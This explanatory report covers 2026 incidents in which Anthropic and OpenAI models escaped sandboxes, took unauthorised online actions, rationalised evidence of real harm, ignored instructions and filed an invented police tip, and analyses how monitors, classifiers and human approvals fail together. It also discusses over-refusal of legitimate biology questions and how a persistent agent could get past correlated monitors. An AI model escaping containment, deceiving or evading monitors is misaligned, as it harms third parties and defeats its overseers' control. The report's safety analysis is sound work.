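Under the rules, testers should also tell a model that it *should not* use the internet, rather than that it *has no* access. The instruction still applies if somebody gets a setting wrong and the model can get online. A claim that it has no access would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the exercise.

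A sealed sandbox would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. When a test needs the internet, safety depends on the other layers, such as clear limits and a monitor that can intervene.

Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks that models practise on) for several weeks. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated classifier. A classifier is harder to use in training than in testing, because a model that loses reward whenever it is caught may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic modified the classifier to reduce that incentive.

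Anthropic had begun looking for faulty environments before the incidents. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To test whether such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model was then willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It had not behaved as badly before this training. The result supports removing faulty environments, though Anthropic doesn't believe they are the only cause.

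### A second explanation

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a longer analysis in September. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that it had been reckless.

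The difference affects which layers are worth adding. If Claude had been honestly mistaken, closing the internet connection would have solved most of the problem. A model that explains away evidence of harm also needs better training, because it may do the same wherever another layer has a gap. In a recreated test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer rate is still too high to rely on without other layers.

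Anthropic also checked which of its other layers would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors reliably caught all three. The hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check Claude's actions in its coding product would have blocked two. But a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious one, because the reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake.

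### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its stronger network controls, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days. It was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

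The new network controls were meant to stop a single compromised program from opening a path to the internet by itself, so they had either failed or not yet reached this part of the system. OpenAI was still moving projects to the new controls in late August, so the second explanation is plausible. Other layers seem to have worked better. In July the agents had been on the internet for eleven days before OpenAI began to investigate properly, whereas in September the pause began on the day the company spotted the problem. OpenAI said that it had contained the incident, and no resulting break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face has come to light.

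OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts about the model's behaviour. After withdrawing that update, the company promised to block launches over bad behaviour, as it did with Astra.

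OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the new defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these problems.

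This was a much better test than replaying the July attack, because the agents were looking for weaknesses that nobody had found yet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that a monitor would notice, so the monitors still matter even though the models are meant to be offline.

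One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so everyone who used the tool still had the flaw months later.

### Anthropic's cut-off in October

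On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time mostly from ordinary tasks rather than hacking tests. Claude had submitted real online forms after being told not to, got around limits on websites and, in one case, run commands on a university's server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. One model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, and the tip was flagged as spam. Anthropic considered the cases much less serious than the earlier ones and thought they had done very little harm, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

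Anthropic had widened its searches in steps, starting in July with about 141,000 records of hacking tests. By September it had scanned roughly 481 million records of many kinds for anything as serious as the four incidents and found no others. The October cases came from a review that also looked for milder misconduct. They are therefore better evidence of where Anthropic had been looking than of whether its August classifier works, because it built that classifier mainly for hacking tests and risky training.

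Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It moved some evaluations offline and dropped others. It also updated its web tools to block unsafe behaviour, and reported that the blocking tools stopped all the disclosed cases. This is reassuring but, as with OpenAI's monitor, doesn't show how the tools would handle a new case. Southern (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the problems had occurred in internal use as well as in tests.

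By mid-October both companies had turned to a simpler measure than any classifier and cut off the models' internet access. A model that never uses the live web in training or testing may be less prepared for it when customers ask it to book a flight or fill in a form, and testers will learn less about how it behaves there. The measure is also only as reliable as the equipment that enforces it, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack had no direct internet access either.

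### Who checks the developers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies that built the layers. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provide the main outside check. They investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, and on 22 October they published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal safeguards. The review, carried out earlier in the year, found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

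That finding matters because OpenAI's argument for resuming its work depends heavily on monitoring. It also shows why outsiders are useful, since OpenAI's estimate of how early the monitor would have raised the alarm assumes the monitor sees what the agents do.

Outside reviewers have worked under varying terms. When METR assessed part of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models, it saw only that report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. But readers have to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review to be published.

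On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data. Anthropic had already agreed to a separate METR investigation of its four incidents. That investigation was to run for at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

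This brings METR closer to the position of an accident investigator, but it still works by agreement, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A congressional inquiry can press a company to hand over documents, but it has no permanent technical staff who could test whether a sandbox is secure.

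Reviewers also have to keep up with the models. On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation into how Anthropic uses AI to develop AI. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A railway can test a brake against trains of known weight and speed, but a sandbox that held in August may have to contain a more capable model by October, so developers need to repeat their escape tests with each new model.

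## Do the safety layers around an AI model fail independently?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied on monitors to catch whatever got past their sandboxes, and on classifiers to stop requests that a model should have refused. Each layer misses some bad actions. The danger comes from the actions that all the layers miss, and a developer cannot calculate how many there are from the layers' separate test scores.

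### Two monitors that each miss 5 per cent

Suppose two monitors watch an AI agent and each misses 5 per cent of its bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the bad actions, or 0.25 per cent. If the misses are correlated, the formula is:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the miss rate of each monitor and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same actions. With a correlation of 0.4, the share of actions that both miss is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215, or 2.15 per cent. That is almost nine times the share they would both miss if their misses were independent.

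| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Second monitor's miss rate on actions the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.73 per cent | 14.5 per cent |
| 0.4 | 2.15 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 1 | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |

As in the beta-factor model for machines, the shared part of the risk soon outweighs the part due to coincidence.

A developer cannot work out the correlation between two monitors' failures from their separate scores. If each monitor misses 50 of 1,000 bad actions, they may miss the same 50 or two completely different sets, so the share that both miss could be anything from zero to 5 per cent. To measure it, the developer has to run both monitors on the same bad actions and count the ones that neither caught. Out of 1,000, both would miss two or three if their failures were independent, and about 21 if the correlation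 were 0.4.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI models that write software and other models that check it. It treats independence as a property of a pair, because a checker may be independent of one model but share the blind spots of another. It proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on one model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If a checker misses 30 per cent of a related model's flaws but 10 per cent of planted ones, the ratio is 3. Under existing standards for software verification, independence instead depends on whether the checkers have separate staff, managers and budgets, a condition that two companies can meet while using the same AI model.

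### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In one set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent agreement. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

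Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. In 2025, Goel and colleagues studied the same problem with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that errors become more alike as models improve. According to Ghanem, they argue that this undermines the use of one model to oversee another.

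Random guessing is a low baseline, because many exam questions have one tempting wrong answer that people also choose. The agreement rate also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both fail on the same question.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right only 80 per cent of the time but made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, so most of the vote's errors came on questions where a correct model was outvoted.

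When one model grades another, a shared mistake looks like a correct answer. Kim and colleagues used some of the most accurate models as judges and compared their marks with the true scores. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, and often overrated those from its own company the most. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

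A monitor that shares an agent's misunderstanding may likewise fail to flag the agent's actions. Answering exam questions is very different from spotting sabotage, so the size of the effect could be quite different too. Some evidence comes from tasks closer to real work. Ghanem cites two 2026 studies that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students, and both found that the programs often failed together. He still regards it as a hypothesis that related models will fail together when one writes the software, another defends it and a third tests it.

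### Training methods with shared weaknesses

Developers often combine several methods of training a model to behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven such methods would fail in the same circumstances. They considered seven conditions that might defeat a method:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for it, in money or in lost performance.
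- Models become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lessons for other situations.

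For each method, they asked whether the condition would remove something the method relies on. Human feedback, for instance, relies on people recognising a good answer, so it may fail once a model's work is too advanced for them to judge. Collusion doesn't threaten it, because no second AI is involved. The counts below come from their table.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
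|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to a behaviour | 2 |
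| Scientist AI | A system built to explain and predict, without goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a new model learns from the result | 2 |

The first three methods share five weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and they depend on somebody judging its work correctly. They also attract companies because they are cheap to use. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition on the list clearly defeats both. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general model trained through debate.

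This count can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't show how likely each condition is or how often a method fails when the condition holds. Splitting one condition into two would also change the totals. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their text is sometimes less favourable to a method than their table. For example, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a problem for that method.

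The table also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, so it doesn't cover most of the layers that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026. But it does give a good reason not to count three kinds of feedback training as three separate layers.

### One setting, two layers

Layers can also fail together for reasons that have little to do with how models reason. In May 2025 Anthropic planned two safeguards against people using its models to build biological weapons. One set of classifiers would block dangerous exchanges immediately, and a more powerful set would check afterwards for attempts to get round the first.

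For the next eleven months, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the cause, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no flagged exchanges to examine, and they could not tell from the empty list alone whether the classifiers were off or nobody had misused the models.

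After finding the gap in April 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations. But Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist, and raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

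If a classifier doesn't run on 1 per cent of the traffic to a model, it will miss at least 1 per cent of dangerous requests, however accurate it is, assuming those requests are spread evenly. A company can look for such gaps by regularly sending a harmless test message through every route to the model and checking that the classifier flags it, as people test smoke detectors.

The same Risk Report describes an employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive contents, and old instructions led it to start more agents that ran without permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs. According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), staff noticed the agents only because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring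 records to confirm this. Anthropic has since been building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

Monitors that check only a sample leave a similar gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's hacking incidents happened in a category of traffic of which it reviewed 0.2 per cent. At that rate, even a monitor that recognises 95 per cent of the bad actions it sees will catch fewer than one in 500 overall. Anthropic extended this monitoring to most of its internal agents in August.

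### Approval by habit

Human approval seems a good addition to automated layers, since people should make different mistakes from a model, but only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do seem to pay attention to larger and less frequent decisions.

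Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests, much as repeated alarms wear down operators in a control room. Anthropic then ran the classifier from its "auto mode", which approves or blocks actions without asking the user, on the same commands. Its figures make it possible to work out how often both layers failed:

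| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 1,053 commands, 110 (10.4 per cent) were missed by both the classifier and people. If their misses had been independent, the figure would have been 9.5 per cent, so the correlation is only about 0.09. People still added very little, because they missed so many commands. The classifier alone let through 116, and adding a human check would have reduced that to 110. People refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 per cent of those it allowed, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both to judge.

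The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual users and small teams. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

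Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### An agent that keeps looking

An AI agent with a goal may try one approach after another until something works, as OpenAI's agents did before they reached Hugging Face. This is the main difference between AI and most of the machinery that engineers protect with layers, which doesn't search for gaps in them. A failure rate from random tests measures how often an ordinary bad action gets through, which can be far lower than the chance that a persistent agent eventually finds a gap.

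If the two monitors fail independently and together let through 0.25 per cent of bad actions, an agent that keeps trying different bad actions has an even chance of getting one past both within about 277 attempts. If the monitors' failures have a correlation of 0.4, it needs only about 32. These figures assume that the agent learns nothing from being blocked, so a capable agent might need fewer.

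Limiting the number of attempts also reduces the risk. In the same calculation, if the system stops the agent after three blocked actions, the agent's chance of success is about 0.75 per cent with independent monitors and 6.3 per cent with correlated ones. Agents working together have to share one limit, since hundreds of them could otherwise make three attempts each.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic admits that a sufficiently aware model could also, in principle, predict some of the uses that Anthropic's monitoring doesn't cover. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they did not name the ones that most worried the company. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new weaknesses, but none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

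Tests by people trying to break a layer show its strength better than random tests do. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented attacks on the auto mode classifier, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. Apollo then tried others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against applying that figure to ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately harder than anything Claude would do unprompted.

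Extra layers still help. Several different kinds of layer are harder for an agent to get past at once than several copies of the same kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers that receive different information. One scans the web pages and files that the agent reads for hidden instructions meant to hijack it. The other, the classifier that approves the agent's actions, receives the user's requests and the proposed action but not the web pages or the agent's own explanations, so neither can mislead it. Anthropic found that the classifier did worse when given this extra material.

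Layers that aren't language models can differ even more. Ghanem suggests programs that check code against fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. These don't share a model's blind spots, but each catches only certain kinds of fault, and a proof can't show that the specification is wrong.

There is some evidence that such combinations work. Anthropic found that its blocking monitors caught the Mythos 5 incident that its reasoning monitor missed. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent of these attacks succeeded with no additional safeguards, and 5.8 per cent succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the model's actions. The reviewer stopped roughly 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

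None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude in auto mode, but this is weak evidence that the classifier works. Without it, only 0.09 per cent of attacks had succeeded against the latest Claude models, which is less than one in 720. The attackers had also designed their attacks against an older Claude model. Attacks developed against the current model and classifier together would be a harder test.

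### Harmless requests that get refused

Every layer that can block an action will sometimes block a harmless one. Independence makes this problem worse because the mistakes add up. If each classifier wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests, two independent classifiers together block about 2 per cent and four block about 4 per cent.

Developers can reduce these refusals by blocking an action only when two checks agree, but the second check then makes the system more lenient. In the auto mode classifier, a quick first stage looks at each action and errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic measured the effect in an earlier test.

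| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Both stages | 0.4 per cent | 17 per cent |

The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from about 85 to 4 in every 1,000. A block usually causes little disruption, since Claude is told the reason and looks for another way to do the task. But the second stage also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The right-hand column is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, so the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be 10 or 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

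Checking also takes time, so Claude Code skips the classifier when the agent only reads files or edits files in the user's own project, where mistakes are easy to undo. Asking a person probably takes even longer. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though the teams that chose it may have been faster already.

Legitimate users lose more when the classifier protects against a catastrophe. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, almost all biology questions were sent to a less capable model, including many about symptoms and laboratory results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced the number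 of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Researchers in virology, toxicology and drug development still cannot use Fable 5 for much of their work, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers wider access. This is a sensible way to reduce wrongful refusals, but it requires a setting that relaxes the classifiers for some people. The eleven-month gap came from applying such a setting to the wrong people, so each exemption needs its own regular test.
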